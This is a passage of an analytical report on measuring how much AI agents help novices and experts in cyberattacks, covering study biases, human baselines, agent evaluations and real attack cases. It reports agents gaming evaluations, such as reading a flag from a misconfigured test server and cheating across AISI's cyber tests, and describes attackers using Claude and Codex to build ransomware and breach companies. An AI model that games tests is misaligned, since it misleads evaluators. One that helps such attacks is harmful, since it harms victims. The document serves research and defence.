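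Novices with a technical background can bias the result in either direction. They do better without AI than the public would, so the skill gap starts smaller and AI has less of it to close. But they may benefit more from AI because they can carry out what it suggests. This second effect probably matters more with agents. Sperisen and colleagues, who used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in their retest, acknowledged that some non-technical people may find installing it daunting. That obstacle would hardly show up in a study of computer science students.

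Participants' practice with AI also matters. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee at an AI company who expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same novice might succeed after six months of learning to use it. The laboratory trial in biology found no clear sign that earlier experience with AI or biology changed how much AI helped people grow cells, but with 153 participants it could easily have missed such a difference.

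### Experts with time to spare

Good security specialists are expensive, and the best have little reason to spend two days in an experiment. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had this problem in law and recruited students because practising lawyers cost too much. In security, Quorum Research's *Recruiting skilled human subjects for IARPA's ReSCIND Project* is a recruiter's pitch to IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Quorum associates the usual ways of finding participants with "low wage, low skill" and proposes social media advertisements offering prizes of up to $10,000.

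If the best experts don't volunteer, novices with AI will look closer to expert level than they are. The effect on compression is less certain because it depends on how much AI would have helped the missing experts. At NeuroGrid, the strongest teams gained the most speed. If the same is true of individuals, leaving out the best experts understates how much AI helps experts, so the gap appears to narrow more than it does.

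### Sorting people by skill

Finding people who can really attack a network takes a lot of work. The GAMBiT project screened 269 candidates and kept 61. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes the three experiments that followed, each with 19 or 20 people across an open and an expert division.

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* reports that holders of the OSCP certificate got further into the network and also scored higher on the project's own skills test. Once the researchers accounted for the certificate, the test score explained only another 5.2 percent of the variation in progress, a small gain for an expensive test. But many capable people have never taken the OSCP exam, so the paper recommends accepting the certificate as a quick way to qualify and using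 the test to find capable people who don't have it.

The studies of AI assistance have mostly used labels that are easier to collect. Basque and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and the computer-based biology study all sorted participants by self-report.

Wrong labels have a predictable effect. Let a be the share of supposed experts who are really novices, and b the share of supposed novices who are really experts. If these people perform like typical members of the group they really belong to, then

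measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

With a and b both at 20 percent, a true gap of 40 points without AI appears as 24, and a true gap of 25 points with AI appears as 15. AI has narrowed the gap by 15 points, but the study reports 9. The same errors make novices with AI look closer to the experts than they are, so unreliable self-reports can lead a study to understate how much AI narrows the gap while supporting a claim that novices have caught up.

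Strict screening avoids this, but it also removes the less skilled people the comparison needs. GAMBiT's participants were all skilled, so its data can't show what beginners do. Lea and colleagues recruited students in the thirteenth week of a course on reverse engineering malware. Of the 63 who submitted work, they excluded 17 for poor performance, so their results describe the better students on that course rather than people new to the subject.

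A study of novices needs an upper limit on knowledge as well as a lower one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, set both limits for its non-experts. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and checked every registration by hand. They ended up with 527 usable teams. Few hacking studies have had the money or time to recruit on that scale.

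### People who won't work without AI

Researchers who measure uplift need people willing to work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. The best evidence of this comes from programming. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second study that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers submitted tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one.

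In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the new data were unreliable. More developers than before had declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", when the same work would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

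The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically significant. METR thinks both figures probably understate the speedup, because the missing people and tasks are the ones for which developers expected AI to help most. Those expectations could be wrong, because METR's earlier work found that developers judge their own speedup badly. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much speedup the missing data could hide. Using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, it arrives at 20 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the data as a whole, but it does not offer the higher figure as a best guess.

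METR's developers were experts, though not in hacking, with a median of ten years' experience. If experienced security specialists behave the same way, those who gain most from AI will stay out of trials that might require them to work without it. The measured uplift for experts will then be too low, and AI will seem to narrow the skill gap more than it does. Novices who depend on AI could also refuse, which would bias the result in the opposite direction, but nobody has published comparable evidence about them. RAND still managed to fill a control group between September 2025 and January 2026. Recruitment would probably be harder for a trial that began now and asked professionals to work without the agents they use every day.

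### Having AI and using it

The top teams in Hack The Box's business contest were the most likely to have registered an agent. In a comparison of AI users with non-users, some of those teams' existing ability would therefore look like an effect of AI. AI could also appear to widen the skill gap when the real cause was that stronger players adopted it first.

A randomised trial determines who gets access to AI, but participants still decide how much to use it. In the laboratory trial in biology, people with AI used anywhere from almost no tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 1.4 million over eight weeks. The researchers had blocked AI for the control group on the study's laptops, but 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to using it occasionally. Excluding those four didn't change any of the conclusions. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating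 to be a much bigger problem for AI trials than for drug trials, because a patient in a control group usually can't get hold of the drug.

Both kinds of behaviour shrink the measured effect. If 80 percent of the AI group and 10 percent of the control group use AI, and AI raises a user's chance of success by 20 points, the two groups will differ by only 14 points, or 20 × (0.8 − 0.1). When experts with access ignore AI more often than novices do, their measured uplift shrinks more, and compression looks larger than it would if everyone used the tool. Tang and colleagues' contest gives some reason to expect experts to ignore AI more often, because trust in the assistant's answers fell most among players who knew more about security.

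Experts' reluctance to use AI should count as part of the result if the goal is to forecast what they will do with AI over the next year, but not if the goal is to estimate what AI would do for an expert who used it fully.

### Leaving early

People who make no progress tend to give up, and AI may change who does. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI helped novices in RAND's trial partly by motivating them to continue. If so, novices without AI are the most likely to quit, and excluding those who quit from the analysis would bias the result.

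Suppose 40 novices work without AI, and 8 succeed and 10 give up. Another 40 work with AI, and 14 succeed and 2 give up. If the study counts everyone, the success rates are 20 and 35 percent, an uplift of 15 points. If it leaves out those who gave up, the rates are 27 and 37 percent, and the uplift falls to 10 points. Experts seem less likely to give up on the same tasks, so their uplift would hardly change, and the study would understate how much AI narrows the gap by about 5 points. Similarly, some developers in a METR study were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

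In the laboratory trial in biology, leaving people out had the opposite effect. Of the 153 participants, 25 left early or missed too many sessions, 13 with AI and 12 without. With all 153 included, AI's benefit in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance. Among the remaining 128, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded against 62.5 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference. AI didn't noticeably change how many people left, but it may have changed which people did. The researchers sensibly based their main conclusions on all 153.

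### What random assignment repairs

Random assignment makes the AI and control groups similar, so a trial with enough participants and few dropouts gives a fair estimate of what AI does for people like those who took part. It doesn't make the participants representative of the public. The biology researchers had to exclude anyone who refused random assignment, so every participant was willing to spend eight weeks without AI. If such people differ from the rest of the public, comparing the two groups won't reveal the difference, because it is present in both.

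Researchers can't randomly assign people to be experts or novices. If experts gain less from AI than novices do, the reason could be their age or lack of practice with chatbots, so the result wouldn't show that training a novice reduces what AI adds.

To deal with differences in AI skill, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest measuring that skill during recruitment, training everyone beforehand, or sorting participants by experience with AI and randomising within each level. The biology researchers gave all their participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. This reduces differences in AI skill, but it also makes participants less like a beginner who has never been taught to use a chatbot.

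### Volunteers and criminals

These studies are ultimately about real attackers, who can't be recruited through advertisements. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers have to use students or professionals instead, and that these participants' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real attackers.

Tang and colleagues paid participants $10 for completing a study that lasted about 24 hours, so hardly anyone can have joined for the money. They presumably wanted to learn or to win. A criminal who wants money has no reason to persist with a hard target if there is an easier one, whereas a participant must attack whatever the researchers have built. RAND's participants had eight hours, but a criminal has no time limit, and a determined beginner might spend weeks on the same problem. With that much time, some novices might succeed without AI, in which case a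 short trial exaggerates how much AI adds. But extra time could also let novices with AI finish the harder chains, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

Fear is even harder to reproduce, because participants don't risk prison by attacking a simulated network. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think this matters. It examined 33 of GAMBiT's participants, who had filled in a questionnaire about their willingness to take risks. People with higher scores made more use of techniques for breaking into machines and for collecting data. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about three times as many break-in techniques, relative to reconnaissance. Whether someone was in the expert or the open division did not predict which techniques they used.

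Kim and colleagues tested many combinations of traits and techniques and describe the individual results as exploratory. All 33 participants were skilled, so the study can't show how beginners behave. But if attitude to risk does affect how people attack, separately from skill, law-abiding volunteers will attack differently from criminals with the same technical ability.

The lack of consequences for being detected probably also makes the skill gap look too small, because a novice with AI whom a real company would catch within an hour can score as well as an expert it would never notice.

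### Pay, and an account of who left

Paying people for success would bring their motives closer to a criminal's and discourage half-hearted attempts. But it also attracts people who expect to succeed, and novices without AI may leave once they see that they won't. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how AI affects freelance programmers' repair of vulnerable code, pays everyone a fixed amount regardless of results. To control quality, it instead excludes anyone who fails both practical training tasks. The biology trial combined hourly pay with a bonus for completing the study, and participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Such a bonus rewards staying rather than succeeding, so it helps with dropouts but does little to imitate a criminal's incentives.

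METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, so that people can't hold back the ones they want to do with AI. Or it could assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. METR expects that people would then hold back fewer tasks, but that more people would be put off taking part and any effect would be harder to detect.

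Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest addressing cheating in the control group with restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay or facing any other penalty. The researchers can then exclude data from those who admit it, but these people may differ from the rest.

If a study reports how many people joined, left and finished in each group, readers can judge how much dropout could have biased the result. A study of how far AI closes the gap between novices and experts has to report these numbers separately for novices and experts, with and without AI. In the biology trial, 11 people left the AI group and 10 left the control group without having grown cells. If all 11 would still have failed had they stayed, and all 10 would have succeeded, the AI group's lead of 13.5 points would shrink to less than half a point.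 In the reverse case, it would grow to about 28 points.

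## AI agents compared with human baselines

Researchers can test an AI agent working alone without recruiting novices or persuading anyone to work without AI. They need people only for comparison, and can often reuse human results collected earlier for another purpose, so these tests are much cheaper than a trial and far more of them exist. But an agent's score means little unless we know how people do on the same task, and this human baseline is often the weakest part of the comparison.

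### Where the baselines come from

The easiest human baseline to obtain is the record of a past contest. Cybench, for instance, rates its challenges by first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. This time can be too low because the fastest of several hundred teams is much quicker than a typical expert, and several people may have worked on the solution. It can also be too high because the clock keeps running while a team works on something else. If a team spends an hour on one challenge and then solves a second in 30 minutes, the recorded time for the second may be 90 minutes.

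Agents can also work on many challenges at once. In a 2025 contest between people and AI on Hack The Box, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Anthropic attributes part of this speed to running several copies of Claude on different challenges. As Anthropic argues, adding copies is easier than finding more experts. But because the copies worked in parallel, the contest didn't measure how quickly Claude solves any one challenge.

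If no contest has used a task, researchers can ask experts how long it would take. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed people on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI accepts that these estimates could be too high or too low. Such errors matter little when the model is much faster than people. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished a reverse engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought an expert might need about 12 hours. Even if an expert needed only four hours, the model would have been more than 20 times faster. Errors matter more when the times are close, because they can change whether the person or the model appears to be ahead.

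Watching professionals do the work gives better evidence, but hiring them is expensive, so studies use only a few. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's network. The best scored more than four times as high as the worst. An agent in the middle of that range could look better or worse than professionals depending on which ones took part.

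Task grades are the loosest kind of human baseline. AISI grades tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, from apprentice to expert. In December 2025, AISI reported that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. It also reported that 2025 was the first year a model completed an expert-level task. Digital Today reported that by April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time on AISI's hardest set of challenges.

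Difficulty grades are based on what people find hard, which may differ from what is hard for AI. The security company Irregular tests models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges involving real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 30 percent of the Medium challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones. Grades can also lead readers to compare a model with an expert's overall ability, but a task that usually takes ten years' experience to solve tests only a small part of what someone learns in that time.

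### RAND's retest

In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges from RAND's human trial to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 for the whole set. The prompts were simple, and the agent needed only a little human supervision to get past hung processes.

RAND researchers ran the agent, and nobody observed novices using it. Sperisen and colleagues nevertheless infer that users with no security expertise can now solve these challenges in less than an hour if they can install Claude Code.

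The inference is fairly strong, because almost anyone could have written the prompts and many people could afford the fees. But a novice would also have to point the agent at the right target, tell a hung process from a slow one, and know what to do if the model refused. When Lin and colleagues tried Claude Code with an older model on their university network, it refused the task. These obstacles look minor to a researcher, but in RAND's human trial AI helped novices most at the start of each chain, which suggests that beginners often get stuck on things an experienced person would barely notice.

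A retest with novices would have settled the matter, though at these prices their time would have cost far more than the AI.

The researchers noticed that one model had built on another model's earlier progress against the same target, which saved time and money. They see this as a warning to organisations that only partly clean up after a break-in. Because at least one attempt didn't start fresh, some of the times and costs may be slightly too low.

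### Nine models on the reverse engineering tasks

*Humans vs. Machines*, published in October 2026, uses a much more careful baseline. The researchers gave nine models the two programs from Basque and colleagues' experiment, a small network server and an encrypted file manager. Each model worked alone and attempted each program five times. The models had the same decompiler as the human participants and, like them, were not allowed to run the programs. For each program, the researchers compared each model's average score with that of the ten people who had earned the most points per minute.

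A model passed if the data ruled out that it was more than one point worse than those ten people on a seven-point scale. Only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 passed on both programs.

| | Server (out of 7) | File manager (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fastest-scoring people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
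| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The three successful models took about 11 minutes per program on average. The ten people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

The researchers also tested three leading commercial models as a group. The table shows that the group failed on the server because Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the chatbots in RAND's 2025 trial, scored so badly that it lowered the group's average.

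The human baseline was demanding, which makes the result more convincing. It used the ten best performances from 48 single sessions, which tends to select people who were having a good day as well as people who were skilled, and some of them had a chatbot's help on the program in question. The marking is a smaller worry. GPT-5.1 marked the explanations, and it agreed with human markers on 94.5 percent of the 200 decisions checked. With seven decisions per explanation, that is roughly one mistake for every two or three explanations. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but a consistent preference for the way AI models write would bias the comparison in the agents' favor.

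Two small programs are a narrow test. *Humans vs. Machines* also examined 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9 to 39.1 percent of them, depending on the type of program, were too long when decompiled to fit into even a million-token context window. The successful agents fetched code from all over the program and rarely went back to it, while people kept returning to functions they had already seen. The agents' approach may work less well when the program doesn't fit.

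The most important comparison for the skill gap is with the novices in the original experiment who had a chatbot. They worked about twice as fast with AI, but most showed much less understanding than these agents do alone. When an agent scores 6 or more out of 7, its user has little to contribute beyond the request.

The software around a model can also make up for the model's weakness. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 on the server when it had to fetch code through the decompiler. It scored 6.8 and passed the one-point test when its prompt contained the whole decompiled program. The change didn't produce a comparable success on the file manager. If others can copy this arrangement, only one person has to discover that it helps.

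### Professionals and agents on a live network

Lin and colleagues tested AI agents and ten security professionals on a live network of about 8,000 machines in a university's computer science department. The professionals were penetration testers, who look for weaknesses with the owner's permission, and other security specialists. They and the agents received ordinary student accounts. The professionals agreed to work for at least ten hours, and the researchers counted only the first ten hours of the agents' work.

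The researchers built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others, gives each specialised instructions and checks their findings before submitting them. They ran it in two configurations. The stronger one used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other used only GPT-5 and outscored half of them.

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but ten is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with ARTEMIS beating anywhere from about 56 percent of such professionals to nearly all of them. They were volunteers recruited through contacts and professional groups, so the uncertainty is larger than that. The ranking also depends on a scoring system that Lin and colleagues devised, which adds points for the seriousness of each weakness to points for the difficulty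 of finding and exploiting it. ARTEMIS came second on seriousness and third on difficulty. The winner had investigated the network from outside before the official start, so ARTEMIS might have come first in a stricter contest.

ARTEMIS made false reports much more often than the professionals did. Of the 22 weaknesses its two configurations submitted, 7 were invalid, or nearly a third, compared with 2 of the 71 the professionals submitted. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. False reports are a serious drawback for a company that pays for a security test, because its staff must investigate each one. They matter less to a criminal, who can try each reported weakness and move on if it doesn't work. But a failed attempt can alert the victim, and a novice may be unable to tell a false lead from a real one that needs more effort.

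Lin and colleagues put the cost of some versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester. The version that came second may have cost a different amount. The $60 is also less than the researchers paid their human testers, which came to $200 an hour for anyone who worked exactly ten hours. Neither the $18 nor the $60 includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them. Cost per hour also isn't quite the right measure, because ARTEMIS had an average of nearly three subordinate models working at once.

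Some agents did poorly on the real network. GPT-5 beat only two of the professionals when run in OpenAI's Codex, where it ended its run in under 20 minutes, and it came last when run in a simpler system called CyAgent. ARTEMIS outscored half of the professionals. A CTF test would have shown little difference between ARTEMIS and CyAgent, which solved 48.6 and 45.9 percent of the CTF challenges in Cybench when both used GPT-5.

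ARTEMIS relies partly on human expertise, because the security researchers who designed it built in their knowledge of how to organise an attack. They published it so that defenders can use it. A novice who runs such a system resembles Schneier's script kiddie, who has someone else's ability without the skill, except that this tool can adapt to a network its makers have never seen.

### Task length in expert hours

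AISI combines its results into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself may take more or less time.

AISI took the approach from METR, which fits a curve relating success to task length. In its simplest form,

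p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h / 4^(1/b). If h is an hour and b is 1, the model has a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 15. Headlines about AI doing "hour-long tasks" therefore need a reliability attached.

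Errors in the human baseline carry over into the measure. If experts overestimated how long every task takes by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but their growth rate would be the same. If they overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was. AISI has just six tasks of eight hours or more, and only a few human timings for them.

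In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80 percent horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any single model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At the 4.7-month rate, the horizon would take a little over two years to grow from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task.

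In results that AISI published in May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, and also on the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a set level. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data don't show where that happens, and the horizon could be 20 hours or 2,000. AISI could still calculate horizons only because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. It says that without this limit, success rates were too high for the calculation to work.

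The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but it makes the newest models look weaker than they are. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that raising such limits changes both how hard a task agents can solve and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. A time horizon measured under a limit is a reasonable guide to the trend, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do by spending more.

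### A range with no planted route

AISI meant its cyber ranges to stay difficult for longer, but by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, by AISI's figures, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. The cheaper model was weaker, and on "The Last Ones" the downloadable models were about seven months behind the best commercial ones.

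AISI put weaknesses in both of these ranges for models to find. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability, although a model with a true success rate of 80 percent would get the same result about 7 percent of the time.

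Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for the test, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The five-hour figure in the headline came from the best single run, which cost about $50. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues use for professionals, $168 would pay for less than three hours of work.

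It is unclear how long people would take. AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and some coverage compared that with the model's five hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months don't show how long a human attacker would need. AISI also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. The result shows that the models can do something difficult, but not whether they are better or worse than any group of people.

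The test also differed from a real attack in ways that helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but no passwords, so they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting through the outer defences. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search, but also fewer people to trick and fewer careless mistakes to exploit.

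AISI saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This matters for the skill gap because earlier research had found that agents needed a person for this. In a study reported by SC Media, agents did well with a clear target and enough direction, but they kept repeating a method after it had failed, while people were better at changing course. The researchers concluded that human direction combined with AI execution worked best. That is probably still true of weaker models and messier targets, but the two Astra models changed course on Zero Energy without anyone telling them to.

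### When the user's skill stops mattering

An agent that performs at expert level alone can shrink the measured skill gap without making novices any more skilled. A simple invented model shows how. Let a be the chance that the agent completes a task by itself. When it fails, a novice can rescue the attempt 10 percent of the time and an expert 60 percent of the time. If everyone can start the agent and nobody makes it worse,

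n₁ = a + (1 − a) × 0.1

e₁ = a + (1 − a) × 0.6

and the gap, e₁ − n₁, is 0.5 × (1 − a). With an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time, experts lead by 40 percentage points. With one that succeeds 95 percent of the time, they lead by 2.5. The experts are just as much better at rescuing a failed attack as they were before, but the agent seldom needs rescuing.

A study would need nearly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 2.5-point gap between novices and experts, so in practice researchers would probably report no difference.

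The small gap also depends on novices getting the agent to run. If three in ten novices never managed to install it but every expert did, the gap in the second example would be about 31 points, and nearly all of it would reflect skill with ordinary software rather than security. Setting up an agent can take this kind of skill even when the prompts are simple. The tester from Include Security gave an agent one-line instructions at BSidesSF, but first built a virtual machine, installed hacking tools on it and wrote a script to download the challenges. The AI itself came with a $100 monthly subscription. A beginner might be able to ask a chatbot how to do the rest of the setup, but nobody seems to have tested how many would succeed.

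Zero Energy shows how quickly a test can go from too hard for agents to too easy. Sol failed every attempt and its successor succeeded in every completed attempt, so a trial lasting months could easily miss the period when the test is neither too hard nor too easy.

Tests that every good agent passes also can't show which agents are better. Kimi K3 matched the best American models on the two reverse engineering programs, but AISI and its American counterpart found that it trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks overall. An agent would have placed second in Tang and colleagues' contest, which suggests that contests have the same problem.

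Harder tests exist, such as FrontierCyber, which requires finding previously unknown weaknesses in real products. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of its Easy challenges and none of the ones that Irregular grades as Elite. A skilled user could still make a difference on such tasks, so human baselines are more necessary there. They are also more expensive, because the tasks take a long time and few experts can do them.

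Agents also pass tests in ways the designers didn't intend. In the study that SC Media describes, one agent found a badly configured server belonging to the test itself and submitted the flag it read there. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score obtained this way isn't comparable with that of a person who solved the task as intended, and it makes the task seem to require less skill than it does. Real attackers cheat too, but a real company's network doesn't contain the answers to a test.

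### No one defending the target

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that nobody was trying to stop the agents. CTF challenges have no active defense, and neither did RAND's attack chains. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the weaknesses of CTFs and describes AISI's plans for ranges with defensive tools. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. Thesis9 concludes that the test does not show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

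Lin and colleagues ran their study on a university's live network, which had firewalls, regular patching and, on its more important systems, intrusion detection software. The university's IT staff knew about the study and approved actions that the security systems had flagged. The agents and the professionals both had this advantage, so the comparison between them was fair, but it measured how well each could find and exploit weaknesses when an alarm had no consequences.

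Active defenders would probably give experts an advantage over novices, because experts can tell an agent to move slowly, avoid certain machines or stop when something looks wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a competent security team most of a day to notice it. Its predecessor would have given them nearly two days, so the time available is shrinking. Agents may also learn to hide without being told how. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges from Irregular at least once, and evasion was one of the three subjects they covered.

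In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Peter Haigh writes that the progress of AI models changes every organisation's risk calculation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the centre's view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards. The centre expects that such attacks would usually be detectable, and warns against concluding that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

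Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests would be much more complex and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill and on whether they had AI of their own. An agent that gets past tired night-shift staff might fail against a specialist team, so researchers would need a human baseline for defence as well as attack.

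## What real attacks show about unskilled attackers

Records of real attacks give some evidence of what beginners do with AI when they choose their own targets, keep what they steal and risk arrest, which experiments can't show. Criminals who use AI leave logs of what they asked for and what the AI did. Since 2025, investigators have recovered several sets of these logs, and AI companies have examined activity on their own systems. In the four cases below, investigators or AI companies concluded that AI had let someone carry out attacks beyond their own ability.

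### Four attackers

In the earliest case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), someone in Britain used Claude to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment for unlocking them. The seller had advertised it on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at $400 to $1,200 depending on the package. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written the encryption, or the parts that evade security software, without Claude. Criminals have long sold ransomware to people who can't write their own, but in this case the seller apparently couldn't write it either. Anthropic published none of the conversations from this case, so outsiders can't check its judgement, and it didn't say how many buyers or victims there were.

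The second case is much larger. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the attacks. Amazon's investigators found a publicly accessible server where the attacker had left attack plans, victims' details and the source code of custom tools. AI had written the plans and the tools. The tools were so numerous and varied that the investigators would normally have attributed them to a well-funded team.

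AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools but couldn't fix a failed attack or adapt when a network differed from the AI's plan. That is a fair bit more skill than a novice has under most of the experiments' definitions.

The June 2026 case of the 14 companies comes closer. An attacker had taken over a stranger's server and was using it as a base. The owner noticed, copied the attacker's working folder and gave it to the malware researchers at OALABS. According to their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the folder held more than 1,000 sessions with AI agents, mostly Claude Code, and records of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

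Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers believed the attacker was unskilled because he often gave only vague instructions and left Claude to look for weaknesses, write the attack code, check that it worked and collect the data. Another reason was that he asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education, and later confirmed his home IP address to it. They believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

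He wasn't helpless, though. The copy of Claude he used belonged to a software developer whose server was broken into in February. The attacker also kept archived copies of other people's AI installations, and Help Net Security reports that stealing and reusing them seems to have been his routine. Claude was also involved in the February break-in, so it is hard to say how much of that routine was his own work.

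The fourth case is in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by Cisco's security research group, Talos, of AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. One person wanted a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Talos judged from the person's questions that they had little understanding of programming and had left all the development to AI. The finished tool worked at least partly, and its owner seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions that could send the traffic. Talos doesn't report that any website went down.

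Some better-known incidents don't belong with these four because the attackers aren't known to be unskilled. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The criminal gave Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, and Anthropic doesn't call them unskilled. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which 1,088 prompts produced 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. It doesn't assess the operator's training. Both cases suggest that one person with AI can do the work of several, which could also be true of an expert.

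### Judging skill from a log

Nobody tested these attackers, so investigators inferred their skill from what the attackers asked, failed to do and carelessly revealed. Some of these clues are more reliable than others.

Vague instructions are weak evidence that an attacker is unskilled, because experts give them too. Include Security's tester used one-line requests, and the resulting log might look much like the log from the 14 companies. Short instructions show that the attacker didn't need much skill, but not that the attacker had none.

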